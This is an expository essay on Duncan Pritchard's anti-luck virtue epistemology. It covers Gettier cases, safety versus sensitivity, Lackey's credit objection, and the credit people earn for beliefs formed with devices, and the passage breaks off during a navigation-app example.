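# Duncan Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology and credit for beliefs formed with tools

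## Pritchard's first theory: knowledge as safe true belief (2005 to 2009)

Anti-luck virtue epistemology is a theory of knowledge with two conditions. A person knows something only if their true belief could not easily have been false, and only if their getting it right is to a significant degree creditable to their own cognitive ability. A cognitive ability is a reliable disposition to form true beliefs, such as good eyesight, that works together with the person's other such dispositions. The ability condition is hard to apply to beliefs formed with tools, because when a person relies mostly on a thermometer, a phone or an AI assistant, it is unclear how much of the success is creditable to them.

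Duncan Pritchard, who developed the theory, is UC Distinguished Professor of Philosophy at the University of California, Irvine, and works mainly in epistemology. His latest book, *Tempting Fate*, is about risk and luck. Shermer (2026) interviewed him about it in *How Much Credit Do You Deserve for Your Life?*

Pritchard's *Epistemic Luck* (2005) started from a single idea that many philosophers treat as a platitude: knowledge excludes luck. The theory that grew out of the book was, roughly, that knowledge is safe true belief, meaning true belief that could not easily have been false. This theory handles most of the standard puzzles well, but a case with a broken thermometer and a hidden helper shows why it is incomplete.

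### Justified true belief and Gettier cases

Plato already saw that believing something true is not enough for knowing it. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates points to a jury that reaches the right verdict through a speaker's rhetoric, or on hearsay. The jurors believe the truth and don't know it. So knowledge needs something more, and before 1963 most epistemologists took the extra ingredient to be justification, meaning roughly good reasons or evidence. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* sets out, a person knows a claim if and only if:

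- the claim is true;
- the person believes it;
- the person has justification for believing it.

Most people who accepted this also accepted that justification can fall short of proof, because if only truth-guaranteeing evidence counted, hardly anyone would know anything about the world around them. But if good evidence can mislead, a justified belief can be true merely by coincidence. Edmund Gettier published two examples of this in 1963. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, yet almost nobody thinks it is knowledge.

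Philosophers now call any example with this structure a Gettier case. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) relies on two simpler ones. In the first, Roddy sees a sheep-shaped object in a field, such as a hairy dog, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the object. In the second, Barney looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, most of the things that look like barns in that area are façades, and he would have mistaken any of them for a real barn.

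Roddy never sees the sheep, whereas Barney sees the barn normally and is lucky only in his surroundings. Pritchard calls this environmental luck, and the difference becomes important later. The verdict that Barney lacks knowledge is also less secure. Ernest Sosa, another leading epistemologist, holds that Barney knows, so Barney's case alone gives a theory rather little support.

The first attempts to repair the definition added a fourth condition. One popular proposal was that the justification must not rest on a false belief, which rules out Smith's case. In 1967, Brian Skyrms described a case that involves no false belief. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck, so he expects the one in his hand to light. Friction can't ignite this match, but a freak burst of radiation lights it just as he strikes it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early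 repairs mostly proceeded one counterexample at a time because nobody had a good account of the luck itself.

### Harmful and harmless luck

Taken at face value, the claim that knowledge excludes luck is false. The *Review of Duncan Pritchard, Epistemic Luck* (2006), in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, gives the examples of detectives who stumble across critical clues and archaeologists who happen upon important finds. We don't say that this luck stops them from knowing what they have found. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, has a similar example, in which Peter walks past at just the right moment to hear two senior colleagues say that the firm will cut budgets by 5 per cent. Peter was there by luck, but given that he heard them clearly, it isn't luck that his belief is true.

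Mylan Engel had made this distinction in 1992. He held that being lucky to have the evidence you have is harmless, but being lucky that your belief is true, given that evidence, is harmful. He called the harmful kind veritic luck. Pritchard kept the name but defined it using possible worlds instead of evidence. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and it is near if little would have to change to get there from the actual world.

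On this account, a lucky event is one that happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. Winning a fair lottery is the standard example. Luck comes in degrees. Someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone whom it misses by several feet, because less would have had to change for it to hit. A true belief is harmfully lucky in this sense if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Roddy's belief is harmfully lucky, since the sheep could easily have wandered into the next field while the hairy dog stayed put. Peter's is not, because if he had walked past a minute later he would have had no belief about the budget at all, not a false one.

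In one chapter of *Epistemic Luck*, Pritchard described another kind of luck that this definition does not rule out. Someone might reliably tell male chicks from female ones but have false beliefs about how she does it and no evidence that she is good at it. Her beliefs about the chicks' sex are also true in nearby worlds, but for all she can tell, they might be guesses. He called this reflective luck and considered it a real shortcoming in a believer's position, but not one that prevents knowledge.

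### Sensitivity and safety

To get from an account of luck to a theory of knowledge, Pritchard needed a condition that shuts the harmful kind out. There were two candidates:

- **Sensitivity**: had the claim been false, the person would not have believed it on the same basis.
- **Safety**: the person's true belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.

Sensitivity and safety differ in which possible worlds matter. Sensitivity depends on whether the person would still believe the claim in the nearest world where it is false, however far off that world is. Safety depends on whether the person would go wrong in any world close to the actual one.

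The choice between sensitivity and safety makes no difference for Roddy and Barney. If the hidden sheep were gone and everything else stayed the same, Roddy would still believe there was a sheep, so his belief is insensitive. The world without the sheep is very close to the actual one, so his belief is also unsafe. Barney's belief is insensitive and unsafe for the same reasons, since he could easily have been looking at a façade and would still have believed it was a barn.

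Safety and sensitivity differ in the case of Ernie, who lives in a high-rise. He drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and, a few moments later, correctly believes that it is in the basement. The chute has a long record without a failure, the building maintains it well, nothing is wrong with it today, and Ernie knows its history. If anyone knows anything about unobserved matters from past experience, Ernie knows this. But if the bag had caught on something on the way down, he would still have believed that it was in the basement. His belief is therefore insensitive, and anyone who requires sensitivity for knowledge has to say that he doesn't know. They would also have to deny a great deal of ordinary inductive knowledge, since Ernie's evidence is about as good as inductive evidence gets.

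The safety test gives a better answer. Quite a lot would have to be different for the bag to get stuck in a sound, well-kept chute, so Ernie could not easily have been wrong. Someone might object that the story doesn't rule out a snag in the shaft that the bag very nearly catches on every time. Pritchard replies that with such a snag, Ernie could easily have been wrong and his belief is unsafe, but we are then no longer inclined to say that he knows. This supports safety better than the original verdict did, because changing a single detail changes both the judgment about safety and the judgment about knowledge.

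Sensitivity has another awkward result. A person sitting in a coffee shop would not believe they were there if they were at the office, so their belief is sensitive. But if they were at home in bed, vividly dreaming of the coffee shop, they would still believe they weren't at home dreaming, so that belief is not sensitive. A theory on which knowledge is sensitive true belief therefore implies that they know they are in the coffee shop but don't know that they aren't at home dreaming of it, even though being in the coffee shop plainly rules out being at home. Even so, Pritchard calls the inductive problem formidable rather than lethal, and he has some sympathy for the view that sensitivity and safety give the same verdicts when properly formulated.

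### How close an error is, and how probable

Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with odds of a million to one. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost, which it has. Luttie also has a losing ticket, knows nothing about the odds, and reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Most people judge that Luttie knows she has lost and Lottie doesn't.

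Lottie and Luttie differ in how much would have to change for each of them to be wrong, and safety concerns this closeness to error. Lottie would be wrong if a few coloured balls fell in a slightly different arrangement. For Luttie to be wrong, someone at the paper would have to type the wrong number despite being careful, and then a series of copy-editors would all have to miss it. Probability can't explain the difference, because Luttie's error is more probable than Lottie's even though it is further away. Newspapers take great care over lottery numbers, but the chance of a misprint is surely higher than one in a million.

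The 2005 version required the belief to be true in "nearly all (if not all)" nearby worlds, so it fails to exclude Lottie, whose ticket loses in nearly all of them. But if the condition allows no nearby errors, it may exclude Ernie too, since there may well be some fairly near world where even a good chute jams. John Greco raised this dilemma in 2007. In *Anti-luck epistemology*, Pritchard (2007) replied to the book's critics by weighting errors by distance, so that safety permits no false beliefs in the closest worlds and increasingly more in worlds further away. Lottie's belief is then unsafe, because her losing ticket could so easily have won, while Ernie's remains safe.

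This matches how people seem to think about danger in general, so it is more than a patch. Pritchard cites psychological research in which people rate a close event as riskier than a remote one even when they know the two are equally probable. He applies the same thought to mountaineering in the October 2026 interview with Shermer, where he rejects the standard view that the level of risk is just the likelihood of the bad outcome.

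The theory's weak spot is the word "nearby". In a review also titled *Epistemic Luck*, Leite (2006) complained that Pritchard gave no theory of which worlds count as nearby, so in many cases nobody can check whether a belief is safe. One of Leite's examples is hard to answer. A person of modest means seems to know that they won't be able to afford a lavish holiday next year. It follows that they won't win a major lottery. But if a win is close enough to make Lottie's belief about her ticket unsafe, it should also be close enough to make the holiday belief unsafe, and that seems too harsh. Leite allowed that the problem may have a solution. Counting what would have to change works for comparing Lottie with Luttie, but it is much less clear how to do the counting in the holiday case.

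### Mathema's calculator

Mathema types 12 × 13 into a calculator, reads 156, and believes that 12 × 13 = 156. The calculator is broken and produces answers at random. Obviously Mathema doesn't know the answer. But 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, near or far, so there is no world where Mathema believes that 12 × 13 = 156 and is wrong. It looks as though any true belief in mathematics is automatically safe, however silly the method behind it. (Sensitivity has the same trouble, as there is no world where the claim is false.)

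The 2005 version of safety avoided the problem by covering only contingent claims, meaning those that could have been false, so it cannot explain Mathema's ignorance. Pritchard later held the method fixed and considered whatever beliefs it produces in nearby worlds, not just the original belief. Mathema's method is to type in the sum and believe the display. In one nearby world the display reads 149, and he believes that 12 × 13 = 149. In another it reads 210. The method produces false beliefs in many nearby worlds, so the belief it produced in the actual world is unsafe, even though its content could not have been false.

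This seems clearly right, but it depends heavily on how one describes the method. Mathema's belief is unsafe if the method is "using this calculator", but it looks much safer if the method is "using a calculator", since most nearby calculators presumably work. Pritchard defines safety relative to a belief's "basis" and deliberately leaves open what a basis is.

### Temp and the direction of fit

Temp judges how warm a room is by reading its thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random within a range, though Temp has no reason to suspect this. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper brings the room to whatever temperature it shows, so Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true.

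Temp's beliefs are also safe, on any version of safety. By stipulation, the helper never fails, so there is no nearby world where Temp reads the thermometer and gets the temperature wrong. Judging the method rather than the particular belief, as with Mathema, changes nothing, because every reading the thermometer might have given would have been correct. Pritchard considers the beliefs sensitive too. Yet it seems plain that nobody can learn the temperature from a broken thermometer.

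The problem is what Pritchard calls the direction of fit. When someone reads a working thermometer, the room's temperature determines the reading and the reading determines the belief, so the belief fits the fact. In Temp's room, the reading still determines the belief, but the helper adjusts the temperature to match the reading, so the fact is made to fit the belief.

Pritchard argues that no condition about possible worlds, however clever, can detect this, and a small example shows why. Suppose that Temp's thermometer could easily have read 18, 20 or 23 degrees, and that an ordinary room down the corridor, with a working thermometer, could easily have been at any of those temperatures. For each nearby world, write down what the person believes and how warm the room is. Both lists pair 18 with 18, 20 with 20 and 23 with 23. Safety depends only on such lists, as does any other rule that requires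 belief and fact to match across some range of worlds. A stricter rule only makes the lists longer. The lists do not show whether belief depends on temperature or temperature on belief. One could add worlds where the helper has gone home, but the example can be set up to make those worlds as remote as we like, and safety tolerates remote errors.

Pritchard makes the same point with an example without a thermometer. René forms beliefs about tomorrow's weather by flipping a coin, and a friendly demon makes the weather match whatever he believes. His beliefs therefore can't be false, but he doesn't know what the weather will be.

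Temp and René are not lucky in the relevant sense, since nothing could easily have gone wrong for them. Their cognitive success (their believing something true) is explained by the helper or the demon, and not by any ability of their own. A defender of the 2005 theory could say that Temp does know the temperature, but Pritchard regards this as a desperate measure. He concluded that knowledge requires ability as well as safety, and called the change an apostasy from his earlier view, though elsewhere he writes that the book never explicitly endorsed the safety-only theory but took it to be viable. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, dates the two-condition account from 2007 onwards.

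Philosophers dispute whether adding an ability condition solves the problem. Pritchard added it to guarantee the right direction of fit, but Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that it still fails to do so. In *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn (2024) return to cases like Mathema's. They argue that the sort of case that led Pritchard to add the ability condition also defeats the completed theory, and that his later restatement of safety in terms of risk doesn't save it.

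## Lackey's objection to the credit view, and Pritchard's two-condition theory (2007 to 2020)

A theory that requires ability as well as safety has to specify how much of the success the person's ability must account for. John Greco and Ernest Sosa already held that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right, and they hoped to explain knowledge through ability alone. In 2007 Jennifer Lackey objected with an example about asking for directions. Pritchard accepted a version of her objection, which is the main reason his ability condition requires less credit than Greco's.

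### The credit view

The credit view is that whoever knows something deserves credit for believing it truly. Lackey rejects the view but explains its appeal by comparing knowledge with basketball. When Allen Iverson, a professional player, makes a three-point shot, his success comes from his athletic ability. If Lackey made one, it would be pure luck. Defenders of the credit view think knowledge is like Iverson's shot and a lucky guess is like hers. This would explain why knowledge excludes luck and what goes wrong in Gettier cases. It would also explain why knowing is better than being right by accident, since people value achievements more than flukes.

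Greco and Sosa understood credit differently. Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, describes Greco's version as causal. On this view, a person deserves credit for a true belief only if their reliable cognitive character is a salient part of what caused them to get it right. Which cause is salient depends partly on what is normal in the situation and on people's interests. For Sosa, a true belief is knowledge when its correctness shows the believer's competence, in roughly the way that a glass's breaking shows its fragility. In Pritchard's illustration, the glass breaks because someone threw it on the floor, but also because it was fragile.

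Strong virtue epistemology turns the credit view into a full theory. It defines knowledge as cognitive success primarily explained by the person's ability, with no separate condition against luck. Roddy, who mistakes a hairy dog for a sheep while a real sheep stands behind it, uses good eyesight and has a true belief. A theory that required only those two things would count him as knowing, but strong virtue epistemology excludes him because his success is primarily explained by the hidden sheep. Lottie, who concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost, is harder to exclude. Her reasoning does seem to explain why she is right, since losing at a million to one is hardly a matter of luck.

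### Morris asks the way

Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult passer-by he sees, who happens to know the city extremely well and tells him the tower is two blocks east of the station. Morris believes it without hesitation.

Lackey thinks it is clear that Morris now knows where the tower is. But he did very little to acquire this true belief, and if anyone deserves credit for it, it seems to be the passer-by. So Morris knows something without deserving credit for it.

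Lackey anticipated the reply that Morris has some reasons of his own, such as general beliefs about how people behave when strangers ask them for directions. She argued that these beliefs explain why he accepted any directions at all, but not why the directions he accepted were true. Morris did use some judgment in choosing an adult to ask, but that judgment would not have ruled out a competent-looking liar.

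Lackey's 2007 argument also covered innate knowledge. If people are born knowing anything, natural selection is presumably the salient cause of their being right, so they deserve no credit for being right. Riggs replies that the mechanism that produces the belief is still the person's own. His reply is hard to judge without an actual example of innate knowledge, and the debate has mostly been about Morris.

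### Praise, attribution and shared credit

Riggs thinks Lackey confuses two meanings of "credit", praise and attribution. Suppose a chess grandmaster beats his nine-year-old child, who learned the game that day. Nobody would praise the grandmaster for it, but the win is clearly attributable to him and wasn't luck. If the credit view is only about attribution, it doesn't matter that Morris did nothing impressive.

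Morris's success must still be attributable to him, and here Riggs disputes Lackey's claim about what Morris's reasons explain. When someone picks a melon by its appearance, using sound beliefs about how ripe melons look, their reasons explain why they picked it and also help to explain why it turned out to be delicious. Morris's reasons for trusting people could likewise help to explain his success, provided that they let him tell good informants from bad ones reasonably well. He could also have withheld belief and asked someone else if the passer-by had been hesitant or shifty.

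Riggs and Greco both reply that people can share credit, even when one contributes more, as the passer-by does. In Greco's example, a player who scores an easy goal after a teammate's brilliant set-up still deserves credit for scoring. In Riggs's example, a river carries a drowning child to the exact spot where someone is standing, and that person lifts the child out. The current contributed more to the rescue, but the person undoubtedly saved the child. Riggs thinks that attribution only ever requires a person to do enough, as this one did.

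Riggs also doubts that Morris knows where the tower is, if he is really as uncritical as the story suggests. If another tourist asked Morris the way a few minutes later, a reasonable person in his place would say that someone had just told him it was two blocks east, and might add that he didn't know whether this was right. People do seem to talk this way. Riggs therefore defends the credit view by raising the standard for knowledge from testimony and lowering the standard for credit, so that anyone who meets the first also meets the second.

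### Lackey's dilemma

In *Knowledge and Credit* (2009), Lackey answered these replies. She had never meant Morris to be gullible. He would ignore an obvious drunk, or anyone who told him that the Sears Tower was in France. But this modest caution does little to explain why he gets the location right. Greco could also require Morris to be able to tell honest, competent strangers from those who only seem so, but hardly anyone can. If the woman in the next seat on a plane says that her name is Amanda and that she is a nurse, most people couldn't tell if she were lying. Yet we would ordinarily say that they learn her name from her.

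Lackey then put her main objection as a dilemma:

- If the standard for credit is high enough to exclude people in Gettier cases, it also excludes Morris.
- If the standard is low enough to include Morris, it also includes people in Gettier cases.

Sharing credit was supposed to help with the second half, by giving Morris credit for a modest contribution. Lackey first compares him with Fiona, who sees the only real barn among façades. Fiona's eyesight does far more to explain her true belief than Morris's choice of an adult human does to explain his, so Fiona meets any standard that Morris meets. The comparison is convincing, but it doesn't refute Sosa, who accepts that people in Fiona's position have a basic kind of knowledge.

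In Sosa's version of shared credit, someone who learns from testimony is like a quarterback who throws a touchdown pass and deserves partial credit for what the whole team achieves. He argued that people in ordinary Gettier cases don't deserve even partial credit, because their ability explains why they have the belief but not why it is true. Lackey therefore needed Gettier cases in which ability helps explain why the belief is true.

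Her first case is Nolan, who looks into a field and believes that there are two sheep in it. One of the animals he sees is a sheep and the other is a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween, but there is a second sheep behind a rock. Nolan's eyesight surely earns him part of the credit. A defender of Sosa could say that Nolan deserves full credit for half of the truth rather than partial credit for all of it.

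Lackey's next case is meant to block this answer. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate secretly removes a negation sign as a joke, and after the second day the roommate adds one somewhere else. The changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. This belief has no half that she got right by herself, yet her careful work must earn her part of the credit for it. To count Morris as knowing and Isabella as not knowing, Sosa would have to describe a kind of partial credit that Morris has and Isabella lacks. That looks very hard, because Isabella did much more than Morris.

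### Jenny and Barney

Pritchard's version of Morris is Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. Pritchard agrees with Lackey that Jenny knows, but he thinks she contributes more than Lackey allows. She would not have asked an obvious tourist, and she would have rejected manifestly false directions. So the case threatens only strong virtue epistemology's claim that a knower must be right primarily because of her own ability, not the weaker idea that knowledge requires ability. Jenny mostly trusts her informant, whose abilities do more to explain why she is right.

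Pritchard doesn't think Greco's analogy of an easy goal helps the credit view. The scorer gets help from a skilful teammate, whereas Jenny simply takes someone's word. People who believe a road sign in a city centre also depend on the skill of others, but they usually have plenty of independent grounds for believing such signs.

Barney, who sees a real barn among façades, poses the opposite problem. His eyesight explains his success, so strong virtue epistemology implies that he knows. Its defenders would have to require more from ability to exclude Barney and less to include Jenny, so any change that helps with one case makes the other worse.

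Greco tried to exclude Barney by arguing that abilities are relative to environments. The baseball player Derek Jeter can hit baseballs in a stadium but presumably not in a war zone, and Barney can likewise recognise barns in ordinary countryside but not among façades. Pritchard replies with the example of a pianist in a dry room that is surrounded by water and could flood at any moment. The ability to play the piano does not include playing underwater, but as long as the room stays dry, she is exercising the same ability she exercises anywhere else. Barney seems to be in the same position, since the façades are nearby but play no part in what he sees.

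### The two-condition definition

Pritchard concluded that excluding luck and requiring ability are separate demands, and that no single condition meets both. On his 2012 definition, a person knows something if and only if their true belief is safe and is the product of their relevant cognitive abilities, in such a way that the safe success is creditable to them "to a significant degree". Like Riggs, he doesn't use "creditable" to mean praiseworthy. A success can be creditable to someone even if they should have spent the time investigating something more worthwhile.

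The definition gives these results:

| Case | Is the belief safe? | Credit due to the person's ability | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roddy, with the hidden sheep | No | Little | No |
| Barney, among the façades | No | Most of it | No |
| Temp, with the hidden helper | Yes | None | No |
| Jenny, asking for directions | Yes, if nobody is out to mislead her | A significant share | Yes |

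Lackey's dilemma works against theories that use credit to distinguish knowledge from Gettier cases. Pritchard's theory escapes it by using safety instead. Isabella's belief is unsafe because her roommate's changes could easily have failed to cancel out, and Nolan's is unsafe because the hidden sheep could easily have wandered off. The theory can therefore give both of them a lot of credit without counting their beliefs as knowledge. The ability condition only has to exclude cases like Temp's, where ability supposedly explains nothing, so it can be weak enough to include Jenny.

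Pritchard's theory doesn't fully answer Lackey's objection, though. It still implies that whoever knows something has a significant share of the credit, and Lackey doubts that Morris deserves even partial credit. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or into the crowd, but has no idea whether the teammate who catches the ball is well placed. Pritchard points to much the same discretion in Jenny's case that Lackey finds insufficient in Morris's. They disagree about how much credit a little discretion earns, and Pritchard's definition doesn't settle that.

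Pritchard also suggests why the concept of knowledge would have two parts. The philosopher Edward Craig had suggested that people first needed the concept to pick out good informants. Pritchard points out that a reliable informant can be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information won't mislead you, and that a person can fit one description without fitting the other. For example, a man might wrongly think he is clairvoyant while his powerful wife fixes horse races to make his predictions come true. Anyone who knows what she is doing can rely on his tips, although he has no ability to predict races.

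Pritchard's example in the other direction is less helpful. In it, we have wrongly heard that a good barn-spotter is surrounded by façades, so we can't rely on him. But since there are no façades, his belief is safe. The example shows that someone can have an ability when we aren't in a position to rely on them, but not that they can have it when their belief is unsafe.

### Knowledge without achievement

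In this debate, an achievement is a success primarily creditable to the person's ability. Strong virtue epistemologists therefore hold that knowledge is a cognitive achievement. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), which Pritchard wrote with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock, he argued that a person can have either knowledge or a cognitive achievement without the other.

Carter quotes Pritchard's example of achievements in general, in which an archer chooses one of several targets at random, shoots well and hits it. Unknown to him, force fields around all the other targets would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed, but hitting the target is still his achievement. By the same reasoning, Barney's true belief about the barn is an achievement, although he doesn't know that it is a barn. Jenny, by contrast, knows the way, but her success isn't her achievement because it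 is primarily creditable to her informant.

The credit view could explain the value of knowledge by the value of achievements, but Pritchard can't do so if some knowledge isn't an achievement. In the book's chapter on anti-luck virtue epistemology, Pritchard claims only that the theory answers those versions of the problem of explaining knowledge's value that don't assume knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Anyone who makes that assumption needs another explanation or has to give the assumption up.

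### Does Barney's ability explain why he is right?

Carter accepts that a belief can be safe without coming from ability. He objects to the claim that a success can come from ability and still be unsafe. That claim is Pritchard's reason for requiring a separate safety condition, and it depends on the Barney case.

According to Carter, Pritchard fails to distinguish two facts: that Barney has a true belief, and that the belief he has is true. Luck prevents knowledge only when it explains the second fact, so Peter could know about the budget cut even though he was lucky to overhear it. Carter argues that the second fact is also the one ability should explain. Barney's eyesight explains why he has a true belief about a barn, but not why that belief is true, because with the same eyesight he would have been wrong in most nearby worlds.

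Carter compares Barney to Phil, a skilful golfer who holes a shot from 300 yards. Phil's skill explains why the ball flew cleanly towards the pin, but not why it dropped into the hole. If Barney is like Phil, his true belief isn't an achievement in the relevant sense, and strong virtue epistemology can deny that he has knowledge without adding a safety condition.

The golf example doesn't transfer very well to Barney's case. The wind and the bounce helped put Phil's ball in the hole, but the façades did nothing to Barney, just as the force fields did nothing to the archer's arrow. Carter's general test is that a success isn't primarily creditable to an ability if the same use of the ability would fail in most nearby worlds. This nearly makes safety part of the meaning of credit, and Pritchard denies that it is. Even if Carter is right about Barney, strong virtue epistemology still has trouble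 with Jenny, whom he sets aside.

Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, gives a sharper argument for the same conclusion. He describes two people who are exact physical duplicates, with the same history, present surroundings and normal surroundings. They form the same true belief on the same basis, but only one of them could easily have gone wrong. Nobody thinks that exercising an ability depends on what merely might have happened, so both exercise their abilities equally, but only the one who could not easily have gone wrong has knowledge. Carter could agree that the abilities are the same and still insist that the two differ in credit for the belief's being true. The disagreement would then be about whether credit depends on what might have happened, which the example can't settle.

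### Temp again, and the word "significant"

Broncano-Berrocal argues that the ability condition doesn't secure the right direction of fit, and also examines whether other virtue theories can. Comparing Temp with Jenny shows why a modest ability condition might have this problem. Temp has good eyesight, reads the dial correctly and, we may suppose, would be suspicious if it showed an absurd temperature. These abilities explain why he believes that the room is at 20 degrees, while the helper explains why the belief is true. But Lackey said much the same about Morris, whose abilities explain why he accepted the directions, while the passer-by's knowledge explains why they were true. If Jenny deserves a significant share of the credit for her discretion, it isn't obvious why Temp deserves none for his careful reading.

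The natural answer is that Jenny's informant knows the city, so the directions depend on where things are, whereas Temp's thermometer doesn't depend on the temperature. That difference is real, but it lies in the informant and the thermometer, so a condition that only measures how much Jenny and Temp contribute could easily miss it. Hudson (2014), in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with another critic, Christoph Kelp, that Pritchard's theory should count Temp as knowing the temperature. Hudson suggests that Pritchard can avoid this by adding a requirement, which Hudson calls controversial.

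Pritchard gives no threshold for significant credit in 2012 or in 2020, though the cases vary widely. Lackey contrasts Morris with someone who investigates the leading historians of the Second World War, compares their credentials and chooses the best one to consult. The person who chooses the historian clearly does significant work and Temp supposedly does none, but the definition lets us place the cases in between only by asking whether the person seems to know. Some vagueness is tolerable, since "know" is probably vague as well. But Pritchard wants the ability condition to explain why Jenny knows and Temp doesn't, and it can't do that if we have to decide who knows before we can apply it.

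### Defeaters and risk

*Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat* (Pritchard 2016) applies the theory to defeaters, which are considerations that take away knowledge a person would otherwise have. Some defeaters are genuine because they expose the person to a significant risk of error, and others because they show that the person's safe success isn't related to their ability in the right way. Pritchard argues that some supposed defeaters are not genuine. Each condition now helps explain defeat as well as knowledge, but the explanation presupposes the right relation between success and ability, which the critics wanted him to spell out.

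The 2020 paper makes a larger change by replacing luck with risk. Applied strictly, Pritchard's account of luck makes a true belief lucky if the person could easily have had no belief at all. Someone might remember when the Battle of Hastings took place, but have confidence that comes and goes for no good reason, so that in many nearby worlds they hesitate and form no belief. The account would deny them knowledge, which seems mistaken because they never get the date wrong. To assess risk, we first have to specify the bad outcome we want to avoid. For knowledge, Pritchard takes this to be a false belief formed on the same basis, so hesitation doesn't count against knowledge. This also gives him a better reason for counting every false answer that Mathema's broken calculator might have produced, and not just errors about 12 × 13.

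Pritchard also uses risk against strong virtue epistemologists, more of whom were accepting by 2020 that Barney knows. He replies that Barney's risk of error is as high as Roddy's, so they can't consistently allow knowledge in one case and deny it in the other. But their reason for denying that Roddy knows is that his ability doesn't explain his success, whereas Barney's ability does explain his. Pritchard's argument will therefore persuade only people who already think that a high risk of error rules out knowledge.

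None of this changes the ability condition. Pritchard describes the new theory as the old one with safety understood in terms of risk, and it still requires only that the safe success be significantly attributable to the person. The 2020 paper doesn't cite Carter's objection or Broncano-Berrocal's. It adds that a relatively low exercise of ability can be enough for knowledge in a friendly environment, which suggests that how much ability a person needs depends on how much the environment helps.

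## Credit for beliefs formed through devices (2010 to 2022)

Someone who looks up a fact on a phone leaves most of the work to the phone, much as Jenny leaves it to her informant. But according to the thesis of extended cognition, a device can sometimes become part of a person's thinking and not just a tool they use. This matters for credit because the device's work would then count as the person's own.

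### Otto's notebook and the fluent phone

Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the extended mind thesis in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. Otto carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he finds in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Their parity principle is that if we would call a process cognitive had it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when part of it happens outside.

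Taken loosely, the principle might cover every shopping list. Clark later proposed three conditions, which Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, adopts as a guide:

- the person has the resource reliably available and typically uses it;
- they accept what it provides more or less automatically, as they would a clear memory;
- they can easily get information from it when they need to.

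Pritchard takes extended cognition for granted and considers what follows for knowledge, but he has doubts about whether Otto's use of his notebook qualifies. Pritchard (2018) points out in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education* that Otto experiences the notebook as something he consults, whereas people don't experience their memories that way. If Otto's case qualifies anyway, far too many other uses of technology will too.

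Pritchard's own example, in *Extended virtue epistemology* (2018), is someone who retrieves information from an iPhone as seamlessly as from memory. Most people don't use a phone this way. Someone who googles how many moons Saturn has knows the answer came from the phone, and Pritchard classes this as using an instrument. He thinks a smartwatch could come closer to working like memory over time. The clearest case would be "neuromedia", technology that makes an answer come to mind just as if the person had remembered it.

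### Integration and instrument use

In 2011 Krist Vaesen argued against the credit view using a case in which a person forms a true belief mostly because of a device, much as Lackey had used Morris. One response is to count only what happens inside the person as their ability. Sosa, for example, describes a competence as having its basis "resident in the competent agent". By definition, a device then can't be part of an ability. Pritchard sees no good reason for this restriction, and his own ability condition doesn't specify where the ability has to be.

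This leaves Pritchard with two ways for a user to earn credit. One is cognitive integration, in which the device and the rest of the person's thinking affect each other. In Pritchard's example of eyesight, seeing something brings back a memory, which raises a question, which makes the person look somewhere else. When someone's eyes and memory disagree, they may discount one, reconcile the two, or wait for more evidence. None of this requires independent reasons for trusting their eyesight. If a device takes part in these exchanges as fluently as eyesight does, it is part of the person's abilities. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard concludes that such successes are no less attributable to the person than those of the unaided mind.

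The other way is to use the device as an instrument and have good reasons for trusting it, such as its track record. The person then earns credit through their own judgment. An astronomer who maps deep space with the Hubble telescope has to know how to direct it and interpret its data. Pritchard calls the result technologically facilitated knowledge. But if she became so practised that using the telescope was almost like using her eyes, it would be part of the process that explains her success, and her knowledge would be extended.

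Pritchard sometimes gives the instrument user too much credit. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, he holds that the user's unextended character almost exclusively explains a success with an instrument. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Jenny, where the passer-by who informs her explains most of her success, since a space telescope surely contributes as much to its user's success as the passer-by does to Jenny's. He doesn't need such a strong claim, and the 2022 paper requires only that the user deserve a significant share of the credit.

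### Three drivers with one navigation app

Suppose that three drivers use the same accurate navigation app, and each correctly believes that the next left leads to the station.

Nadia has driven with the app for years and glances at it as habitually as at her mirrors. The map reminds her of streets she knows, and its display changes with the streets she picks. If it shows an open road where she sees a barrier, she slows down and looks for another way, without considering how reliable the app is in general. If this interaction is fluent enough, the app is part of her ability to navigate, and she deserves the credit for finding her way.

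Owen is visiting the city and treats the app as an instrument. He knows that it was right on earlier trips, that its maps are recent and that it loses its signal in tunnels. He knows where the station is because his judgment about when to trust the app explains a significant part of his success.

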